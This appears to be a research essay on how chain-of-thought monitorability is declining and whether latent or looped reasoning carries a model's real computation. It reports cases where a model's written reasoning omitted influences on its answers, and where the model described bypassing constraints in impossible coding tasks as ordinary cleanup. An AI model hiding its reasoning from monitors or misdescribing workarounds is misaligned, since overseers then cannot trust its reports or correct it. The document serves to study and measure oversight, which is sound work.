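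Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with a string of expletives. From the article, Greenblatt gathered that Astra's recurrence was limited and that the model still depended on written reasoning, though less than before. He feared that developers would next add loops until a model reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. He had recently helped investigate the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought.

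Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He said he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". He also said that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low, but still found the direction worrying and urged him to help set an industry-wide standard. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the people on both sides of the argument, including Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper on monitorability.

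His reply neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the same post. The figure could describe an ordinary stack of layers or a looped model, since a model with half as many layers as GPT-4 would be twice as deep if it ran them all four times. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert the comparison into a number of steps.

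Hashim draws the reassuring conclusion that, because GPT-4 could do little in one step, a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. But two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they have learned to do with that depth, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Whether Astra still needs to write down its reasoning has to be measured, and OpenAI published some measurements along with the model.

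### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI had Astra perform tasks, then gave its written reasoning to a second model, the monitor, which answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI then checked the monitor's verdicts against known facts. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

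At most lengths of written reasoning, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from short chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and some of which were empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra wrote more.

In two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions, OpenAI changed something in the task that shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning still gave what looked like an independent justification. The hint experiments test for the same kind of omission, and a longer chain of thought didn't prevent it. Oddly, in the health tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

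A milder problem appeared in programming tasks that couldn't be completed honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. A monitor can still see that something was done, but gets a vaguer account of why.

OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off, and reports that it could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could without theirs. Without a chain of thought, a model might instead work through the steps in its answer or in its requests to other programs. OpenAI therefore included tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, which leaves no room for either, and Astra outperformed earlier models on those too.

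Related tests measure how far a model can control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI's test suite, CoT-Control, takes ordinary exam questions and adds an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. In September, AISI ran its own version and also tested mathematics without written steps.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
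|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed the instruction | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI: samples that obeyed the instruction | not reported | 48% | 93% |
| AISI: difficulty of mathematics solved without written steps, in minutes of human work | not reported | 3.6 | 30.9 |

A fluent, readable chain of thought can be irrelevant to the answer that follows it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named a candidate in their reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct name. This isn't evidence of extended hidden reasoning, because remembering a name doesn't take a long series of steps.

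In its later tests, AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These models had explicit instructions to leave the content out, and AISI had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

There is also evidence that Astra needs to write out its reasoning on harder problems. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems during a programming job, choosing problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra mathematics every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. This supports Hashim's conclusion better than the comparison with GPT-4 does, at least for mathematics of this difficulty.

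### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

AISI gives a model problems from mathematics competitions and requires an answer with no written working. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is the estimated time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. A model with a horizon of 30 minutes solves about half of the problems that would take a person 30 minutes, though the model itself may answer in a second or less.

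In September, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI returned to the subject on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra's horizon is now estimated at about 40 minutes of work for a strong competition student, and no model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. This six- to sevenfold increase is somewhat smaller than the one in September, but it is measured against the best of the earlier models.

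The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The time a student needs ranks problems by difficulty, but it can't be converted into the number of serial steps Astra performed. A student who takes 40 minutes spends much of that time on approaches that fail, on writing and on checking. A model that recognizes the type of problem from its training may go straight to a method that works. It can also do many calculations in parallel within a layer, while a student has to do them one at a time.

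Some of the increase may come from recalling answers, which takes little computation, rather than from reasoning. In September, AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because of contamination: some of the problems or their solutions could have been in Astra's training data. A second round of testing addresses this only if it uses problems that can't have been in that data. OpenAI found that Astra does more without written reasoning on a wider range of tasks, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole increase. However, OpenAI gave no comparable figure in minutes.

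A horizon of 40 minutes in competition mathematics also doesn't mean that Astra could plan 40 minutes of office work or programming without writing anything down. Each competition problem has one short answer, and the question contains everything needed to find it. An agent doing a long job on a computer has to respond to results it can't predict, and every action it takes leaves a trace. AISI didn't have time in September to test Astra's monitorability on tasks of that sort.

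### Did looping cause the change?

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. He attributed its lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out architectural changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought as causes. He still found the trend deeply worrying.

OpenAI's official wording is narrower than Korbak's. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it doesn't say the same about Astra's ability to solve problems without one. Recurrent depth would probably affect that ability most directly, because it adds computation before the first word. OpenAI found that the two abilities have risen together, which makes a shared cause plausible but doesn't identify it.

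OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's written reasoning to any significant degree. If so, the mechanism in Google's small experiment isn't the explanation here. Indirect training pressure is harder to rule out. Pachocki noted that reasoning models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, much of which developers have to supervise. Training that shapes those messages may also shape the reasoning around them.

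*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines the looping hypothesis. Raschka argues that a stronger model needs to write out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He notes that in OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. He accepts that Astra's monitorability has declined, but sees no evidence that the loops are to blame.

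Raschka's argument explains well why Astra writes less, and it fits OpenAI's finding that short chains of thought account for most of the gap. The reader loses nothing if the model wrote less because it took fewer wrong turns. But fewer wrong turns can't explain the health tests, where Astra's reasoning failed to mention a real influence on its answers even when the reasoning was longer. They also can't fully explain why Astra now solves harder problems without writing any reasoning. Unless it remembers the solutions to those problems, it must work them out in its hidden states.

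OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) tests how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect two abilities, solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what the chain contains. The paper uses these abilities as stand-ins for monitorability, which it doesn't measure directly. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

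They found that the ability to work without writing improves as the perplexity of the pretrained model falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Developers have worked for years to lower perplexity because models that predict text better are usually better at other tasks too. A likely reason is that texts often state a result without the working. A model has to derive such a result in its layers to predict it, so pretraining rewards computation that leaves no written trace.

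This result supports Korbak's explanation. Astra would probably have become better at unwritten reasoning even with an ordinary architecture, by being a better model. But OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so Korbak's explanation and the looping hypothesis can both be true. The study doesn't show how much architecture mattered in Astra.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that this control grew with model size but shrank quickly with more training after pretraining. In Astra, however, it grew during reinforcement learning. Greater intelligence alone doesn't explain this reversal, so something about the training or the data has probably changed as well.

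Pachocki's figure for depth doesn't settle the matter either. It applied to OpenAI's frontier models at the time. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, Astra is at most four times as deep as Sol, with Sol at half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra at twice. Astra may equally be no deeper than Sol. Its time horizon without writing grew eight- to ninefold in AISI's September test. Greater depth could still explain that growth, because there is no reason to expect minutes of human work to grow in proportion to depth. For example, a model with room for nine steps in a row can't solve a problem that needs ten, but one more step of depth can make it solvable.

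What developers could do about the decline depends on its cause. They could remove loops from the next model or agree on a maximum depth, but they can hardly agree to stop improving their models' predictions without giving up much of what they are trying to build. If Korbak is right, the written trace will become less informative in any architecture. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion in November, when it said it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Greenblatt's concern doesn't depend on whether Korbak is right, because he was mainly worried about how many loops later models will have, and an ordinary rise in unwritten ability would add to the effect of those loops.

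A better test would compare models of equal perplexity with and without loops. If looping contributes, the looped model should solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that architectural improvements such as Astra's reported looping can raise this ability further. The post also asks every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to time horizons in its models. OpenAI has done so, but outsiders can't easily check the result for Astra because OpenAI doesn't plan to offer the setting that turns off the model's written reasoning.

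## Do the latent steps carry the reasoning?

A model that produces continuous thoughts before its answer may not reason in them. It could solve the problem while reading the question, or guess from some feature of the wording, and produce the thoughts only because it was trained to. If so, these latent steps contain no private reasoning.

### Why a pattern in the states isn't enough

Some latent states appear to contain reasoning. Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut's thoughts seem to explore several paths at once and then settle on the right one, and other researchers have decoded the intermediate results of sums. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such patterns depend on the feedback loop. They trained a control model, Pause-as-Thought, on Coconut's schedule but replaced the continuous thoughts with learned vectors.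 These vectors are the same for every question, and there is no feedback from one to the next.

One of the tests, ProsQA, is a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to follow a chain of statements such as "every zumpus is a jompus" to decide which of two categories something belongs to. The control showed the same apparent search as Coconut, as probability concentrated on the categories that lead to the right answer. On arithmetic, intermediate results appeared in the control's states more often than in CODI's. So neither pattern is evidence that feeding states back produces the reasoning.

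A state can also contain a number that has no effect on the answer. To find out whether the number matters, an experimenter has to intervene by deleting a latent step, perturbing it, or replacing it with a step from another problem, and then see whether the answer changes.

### What deletion and swapping should do

Suppose a model receives three numbers. It has to multiply the first two and add one, then multiply the result by the third and add one. For 4, 5 and 2, the working is:

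4 × 5 + 1 = 21
21 × 2 + 1 = 43

For a second problem with the numbers 3, 4 and 3, it is:

3 × 4 + 1 = 13
13 × 3 + 1 = 40

A model works on two problems, taking a few latent steps on each. An experimenter deletes the steps from the first problem or replaces them with the steps from the second.

If the latent steps compute the 21, deleting them should usually make the answer wrong. Swapping in the other problem's steps would give the model 13 instead. If it still takes the final 2 from the question, it will answer 13 × 2 + 1 = 27. Neither problem has that answer, so it would be hard to explain unless the steps carried the intermediate result. An answer of 40 would suggest that they carried the finished answer.

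The latent steps might instead only give the model more processing. At each extra position, all the layers run again with access to the question, and the starting vector may not matter. Deleting the steps would then cause errors, but the model would still answer 43 after a swap because it would recompute what it needed from the question. The results would be the same if the steps were placeholders that contributed nothing, and the model failed without them only because it had learned to answer after a certain number of latent positions. Adding positions can help distinguish extra processing from placeholders, since only useful processing should raise accuracy.

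| What the latent steps do | After deletion | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the intermediate result | Usually wrong | 27 |
| Give more processing, or hold a place | Often wrong | 43 |
| Nothing; the model ignores them | 43 | 43 |

Deleting the latent steps can understate or overstate how much a model relies on them. Aswal and colleagues point out that networks often have several routes to the same answer, so a model might use its latent steps when they are present and another route when they are missing. Deletion can also break a model that did not rely on the steps, because it has never seen the latent-mode markers with nothing between them.

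### Evidence for placeholders and shortcuts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to solve logic puzzles by reasoning either in words or in five continuous thoughts. They then gave the models harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, estimated from those states how harmful each request was. The researchers shifted the states just far enough to lower that estimate and checked whether the model complied with the request.

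With Llama 3 8B, shifting the written reasoning worked for 50 percent of requests, while shifting the continuous thoughts worked for 5 percent. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 58 percent and zero. The difference was much smaller with Qwen 2.5 7B, at 12 and 10 percent.

They also swapped reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 62.8 to 43.4 percent when it received another question's written reasoning. With another question's continuous thoughts, its accuracy stayed at about 61 percent, although 17.9 percent of its answers changed. For the other models, between 8 and 23 percent of answers changed. The continuous thoughts therefore had some influence on the answers but did almost nothing to make them more accurate.

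These tests may have required little multi-step reasoning. Refusing a harmful request doesn't take a chain of intermediate results, and many exam questions mainly require recalling a fact. The swap is good evidence that the models didn't need continuous thoughts for MMLU, but weaker evidence that they don't need them for problems with several steps.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer without any reasoning. They used it to train Llama 3 on exam questions where option C was correct about 75 percent of the time. On a balanced test, about 70 percent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30 percent after normal training. In another experiment, they trained the model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, and added passages that were about the correct answer but didn't state it. The model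 then scored nearly 100 percent when the added passage favoured the right answer, 13 percent with no passage, and almost zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

Most of the HotpotQA shortcut appeared in the second round of training, when latent steps first replaced written ones, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the latent steps. But the second round also trained the model on the biased data again, which could have strengthened the shortcut by itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of why Coconut uses shortcuts is largely speculative.

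*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It changed one link in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other candidate answer became correct. Among the puzzles it had originally solved, a GPT-2 model that reasoned in words switched to the new answer 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent for Coconut and 3.8 percent for CODI. During Coconut's training, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent while its switching rate fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent, so it was depending less on the chain of statements that determined the correct answer.

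### Compressed reasoning steps?

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Coconut and CODI in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with six latent vectors, mainly on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A linear map could turn the latent vectors into close approximations of the hidden states a model produces when it writes out the same steps. They interpret the vectors as compressed reasoning steps and call the early ones "causal hubs".

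| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete all six latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep the first vector, delete the rest | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards a stored solution's | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early vector towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Swap in another problem's latent vectors | 2.5% |
| Swap in another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% |

These numbers don't support the conclusion well. Deleting every latent vector left almost nine in ten answers unchanged. Keeping the first vector prevented only two of the 10.7 percentage points of change, barely more than an equal share for one of six vectors. The nudges show that later computation responds to an early vector, but the experimenters chose the direction that would make the correct answer more likely. A model can respond to information added to a vector without normally storing anything useful there.

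The most informative intervention is the swap, which changed only about a quarter as many answers as deletion did. If the vectors carried intermediate results, wrong ones should do at least as much damage as missing ones. Chang and colleagues still describe the swap as transferring reasoning plans, because their measure of movement towards the other problem's answer was 48.3 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for written reasoning. If that measure counts even the slightest shifts, chance alone would produce about 50 percent. Together, their interventions are consistent with some latent steps being placeholders and others being ignored, so Chang and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues more in interpretation than in results.

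*CALR* (2026) studies models that learn latent steps from images of written reasoning. It reports that one such model's accuracy fell from 43 percent to 1 percent when its latent vectors were missing or random, but was 42 percent with vectors from a different problem and 43 percent with constant vectors. The model needed suitable vectors as placeholders, but they didn't have to contain information about the problem it was solving.

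### Arithmetic and logic puzzles give different results

Aswal and colleagues trained separate models on ProsQA and on arithmetic problems from GSM8K, then deleted all six latent steps from each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the deletion.

| Model | ProsQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
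| GPT-2, Pause-as-Thought | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Pause-as-Thought | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |

On ProsQA, the models did just as well without their latent steps. On arithmetic, removing the steps made every model less accurate, including the controls, whose fixed vectors can't carry information from an earlier step. The Llama control lost almost all its accuracy, so it must have depended on the processing at those positions or on the placeholder itself. Coconut's similar loss therefore doesn't prove that its thoughts carry intermediate results.

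To test the content of the thoughts, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem and then on a partner problem with a different answer. They repeated the partner run with some of the hidden states from the first problem inserted. Their score measures how far this restores the model's original behaviour:

recovery = 1 − D(partner run with inserted states) / D(partner run)

D is the distance between a run's word probabilities and those of the original run. A score of 1 means the inserted states completely restored the original behaviour, and 0 means they had no effect.

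On ProsQA, inserting the thoughts restored none of the original behaviour. On arithmetic in GPT-2, inserting all the thoughts together restored the original behaviour of Coconut and CODI better than inserting the states from the question did, so these thoughts carried information specific to the problem. In Llama, the same was true of CODI, but Coconut's thoughts restored almost nothing, even though deleting them had lowered its score by 21 percentage points. We would expect this if Coconut's thoughts in Llama served as extra processing or a placeholder. The same training method can therefore produce thoughts that carry problem-specific information in one model but not in another.

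One variant of Coconut seems to contradict this. Aswal and colleagues mixed examples from different stages of training, so the model continued to train on examples with fewer latent steps and more written ones. When they deleted the thoughts of the GPT-2 version, its arithmetic accuracy rose from 30.8 to 39.1 percent. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a similar variant in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, and it wrote out the remaining reasoning in words when given fewer latent steps. This likely explains the improvement. If the first variant does the same, deleting its thoughts moved the reasoning into text rather than removing it. That would fit its score, which is close to the 41.9 percent that GPT-2 reached with ordinary written reasoning.

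Aswal and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much influence a model's thoughts have, rather than ask whether the model uses them. Even on ProsQA, they could change GPT-2's answers by amplifying the few directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, while amplifying random directions had much less effect. But some of these amplifications were as large as a hundredfold, and produced vectors that never occur in normal use. The experiment shows that the thoughts can affect the answer, but they may still have almost no effect in practice.

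### A case where the steps hold intermediate results

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found much clearer signs of step-by-step computation. They trained a small three-layer CODI model with six latent steps on sums like the example above, except that the model keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 50. The working for 4, 5 and 2 stays the same because no result reaches 50.

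Liang and Pan changed one input number, which made the answer wrong, then restored hidden states from the correct run one position at a time. When they changed the second number, restoring the state at the marker that opens latent mode brought accuracy back to 100 percent. Restoring the first latent step brought back about 80 percent, and the second about 70 percent in the earlier layers. When they changed the third number, restoring the latent steps didn't help, but restoring the state just before the answer could correct every case.

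So in the example, the 21 passes through the start of the latent phase, while the 2 goes directly from the question to the answer, and a swap should therefore produce 27. But the model seems to work out most of the 21 by the time it reaches the opening marker, before the first continuous thought. Restoring the later latent steps had no effect, even though the 21 could be decoded from all six. The latent steps held this intermediate result but contributed little to calculating it.

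On problems with three multiplications, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably decodable, even when the model was given up to 20 latent steps.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the earlier working a model has to retain. When the divisor is 50 and the next multiplier is 10, the result after adding one can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, whatever came before. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information like this, so the model can often do well by keeping a rough summary of the early steps and computing the last few properly. When the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no multiplication loses information, so every earlier step still matters.

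CODI's accuracy over sums of all lengths follows this pattern. It scored 91 percent with a divisor of 48, 44 percent with 50, and only 9 percent with 41. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100 percent with 41. CODI also scored only 17 percent with 46, which isn't prime. But most of the multipliers that lose information with 46 only halve the number of possible results, so the model still has to store a lot.

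A different design can spread the work over more steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested models on chains of links in a graph, replacing one latent step with the corresponding step from an altered graph. In one model, replacing an early step affected the answer if the graphs differed near the start of the chain, but if they differed deeper in the chain, only replacing a later step did. A search that advances through the graph should produce this pattern. The pattern was less clear in a second latent model, and even in the first, one latent step could cover more than one link. So graph puzzles don't always lead models to ignore their latent steps, although the ProsQA results might suggest that they do.

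### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the form of the question. Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one asking for a number and the other offering two answers to choose from. As training went on, replacing the latent states with noise changed more answers in the numerical version and fewer in the multiple-choice version. Swapping in states from other questions produced the same pattern. A model that only has to choose between two answers may be able to do so without calculating either. ProsQA and MMLU also offer a choice of answers, and latent states did little to help models answer correctly on either.

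Stronger models also seem to depend less on their latent steps. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent step at a time to zero in GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. In several cases this changed 10 to 20 percent or more of the answers to GSM8K problems, but far fewer answers changed in the stronger models. Those models may solve more of the problem while processing the question. This would help explain why Chang and colleagues found so little effect in still larger models, on problems where GPT-2's latent steps mattered a great deal.

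How much a model relies on its latent steps also depends on how it was trained. Cui and colleagues added noise about a hundred times as large as the latent vectors. On GSM8K, this cut the accuracy of a Llama model trained with CODI from 56 to 27 percent. With SIM-CoT, which trains each latent vector to encode a particular written step, accuracy fell from 56 to 10 percent. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model is less likely to bypass its latent steps when training ties them closely to written ones than when training leaves it freer to find a shortcut, as Coconut and CODI do.

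Pretraining on ordinary text may make latent steps less likely to carry the reasoning. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found signs that latent thoughts held several possibilities at once only in models trained with latent thoughts from the start. Models first trained to predict ordinary text and then switched to latent thoughts learned shortcuts instead.

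The choice of intervention can change the result even within one model. When Jin and colleagues replaced all the latent states of a Llama model trained with CODI on ProsQA, average states changed 0.4 percent of its answers, random noise changed 1.4 percent, and zeros changed 37 percent. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found a larger contrast in a 14-billion-parameter model that played chess with latent steps. Replacing its latent thoughts with a fixed vector or with noise of the same size did not change how often it chose a legal move, and removing them did slight harm. When they were replaced with zeros, the model made legal moves only 1 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 9 percent afterwards. These models normally receive nothing like a zero vector, so the damage may show only that zeros disrupt them. The same doubt applies to the step-by-step results of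 Li and colleagues, who also used zeros.

A swap can also miss real computation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vectors that enter the model at the latent positions, but the layers above could still attend to the original question and might have used it to rebuild what the swap removed. To rule this out, an experimenter also has to replace what those layers compute and store.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied filler tokens, which are written words unrelated to the problem. In earlier experiments by Greenblatt, adding 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 to 34 percent on questions that require linking three facts. The counting tokens are the same for every question, so swapping them between questions would change nothing. But when the researchers transplanted the stored keys and values at filler positions, they found that the contents were specific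 to each question and affected the answer. Extra processing can therefore produce intermediate results even when its input vectors are interchangeable, and some continuous thoughts that look like placeholders may work similarly.

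## What do existing interpretability tools recover from latent steps?

On arithmetic problems, researchers can often read a small model's intermediate results from its latent vectors using the logit lens, linear probes and activation patching, which were first developed for ordinary language models. These tools work best on models trained with Coconut or CODI. On the looped model Huginn, what researchers find depends on which layer they examine and how they examine it.

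We can compare the tools on one word problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, gave to a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. In the problem, Ali has won 22 medals for counting, and Izzy has 5 fewer. The judges have awarded ten times as many medals as Ali and Izzy have together, and the model has to work out how many that is.

22 − 5 = 17
22 + 17 = 39
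39 × 10 = 390

The model answered 390 without writing down the 17 or the 39.

### What each tool can show

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the vector it receives. The final hidden state h_L is therefore an earlier state hₖ plus the contributions f of all the layers in between:

h_L = hₖ + fₖ₊₁ + … + f_L

The logit lens relies on this structure, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains. It ignores the later contributions and applies the model's output layer W to the earlier state:

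Pₖ(token) = softmax(W · Norm(hₖ))

Norm is the rescaling the model always applies before its output layer. A continuous thought comes from the model's last layer, so the lens leaves out no later contributions. It therefore gives exactly the word the model would have favoured if it had been writing text.

If the lens ranks "17" first at some latent step, the vector has a component in the direction that W maps to "17", but later steps may not use that component. Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results with the lens even in control models that had no feedback between steps. If "17" doesn't appear, the model may still represent it in a direction that W doesn't map to that token. The lens also works one token at a time, so it can miss a number that the tokenizer splits into pieces or an idea that takes several words.

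A variant of the logit lens called the tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer to make up for the missing contributions of later layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the plain logit lens because the paper measures how close a state already is to the answer, whereas the tuned lens estimates what the state will become.

A linear probe replaces W with weights A and b that a researcher trains to answer one question:

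P(value) = softmax(A h + b)

To train a probe for Izzy's medals, the researcher would collect hidden states from many versions of the problem, label each with the right number, fit A and b on some of them and test on the rest. A probe can find information in directions that don't affect W's output. In their three-layer CODI model, Liang and Pan found that the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 36 to 71 percent, depending on the latent step, while a probe identified it with near certainty at all six steps.

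A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, or something closely correlated with it, in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. If a probe fails, the information may still be encoded in a more complicated way or spread over several vectors. The researcher also has to know what to look for before training the probe.

Activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, can show whether the model uses what a vector contains. Suppose a researcher replaces the vector that holds the total, 39, with the one that holds 41 in a run where Ali has 23 medals. If the model uses this vector, it should answer 410. If it still answers 390, it may not use the vector, or it may have another copy of the 39.

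Such copies do exist. When Liang and Pan stopped their model's answer position from attending to the latent steps and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. Restoring access to any one of the first four latent steps brought back most of the accuracy, while restoring access to a single marker did not. So each of the four steps held enough information for the model to finish the sum, and a researcher who altered only one of them could easily conclude that it didn't matter.

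### Where CODI keeps its intermediate results

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search method depends on an earlier finding that, on three-step problems, CODI stores the first two results in its third and fifth latent vectors.

The experiments behind this finding used the same kind of model, CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, and 1,000 problems generated from 20 templates. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. At most other vectors, it showed words that made little sense, with low probabilities. The 24 didn't appear, probably because the written solutions in CODI's training data leave out the last step.

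The intermediate results had high probabilities even on problems that the model got wrong, so the lens alone couldn't show whether they affected the answer. To test this, the experimenters replaced one vector at a time with an average of the vectors from other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate results, the average preserved the results but not the other details of the original problem, and accuracy didn't change. When the intermediate results were different, accuracy fell, but only if the experimenters replaced the third or fifth vector.

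The experimenters also wrote a different value into the fifth vector. The model then gave the answer implied by that value much more often than it did after a random replacement. However, the effect was far from reliable, and the model could usually still use the original question.

To remove this fallback, they obscured the numbers in the question by averaging its hidden states over 50 versions of each problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. When they restored its original latent vectors, accuracy rose to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent on intact problems. Averaged vectors worked just as well if they had the right intermediate results, and didn't help at all if they had the wrong ones. So these vectors seem to contribute little besides the intermediate results, and even correct results often aren't enough for the model to finish without the question.

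*Scratchpad Thinking* proposes a more general pattern for CODI, in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar pattern in a CODI model based on GPT-2. They didn't find it in Coconut, and the two kinds of step didn't clearly alternate in the CODI model based on Llama. An observer who has found where one model stores its numbers may therefore have to repeat the work for another model.

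### Looking for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how often such readings succeed across a set of problems. They first checked whether the models needed the latent steps, by inserting early the marker that ends latent mode. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent steps, so there was little point in decoding those steps. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 models used 54 to 69 percent of their latent steps before their answers stopped changing, and the Llama models used 23 to 38 percent.

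They also trained models that could answer directly, after written steps, or after latent steps. This makes the comparison fairer, since all three modes benefit from the same training on written solutions. On arithmetic, latent steps raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points over direct answers in the GPT-2 version of CODI. In the other three models, the change ranged from -2.4 to +0.9 points. Many problems that a model appears to solve in latent steps may therefore be ones it could learn to answer directly.

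They applied the logit lens to each latent vector and kept the ten highest-ranked words. A program then searched these words for the known solution, working backward from the last step. For the medals problem, it would look for the 39 that leads to 390, then the 17 and 22 that lead to 39, and so on. Each number had to appear before the result that depends on it. The program ignored plus and minus signs, which the models rarely show.

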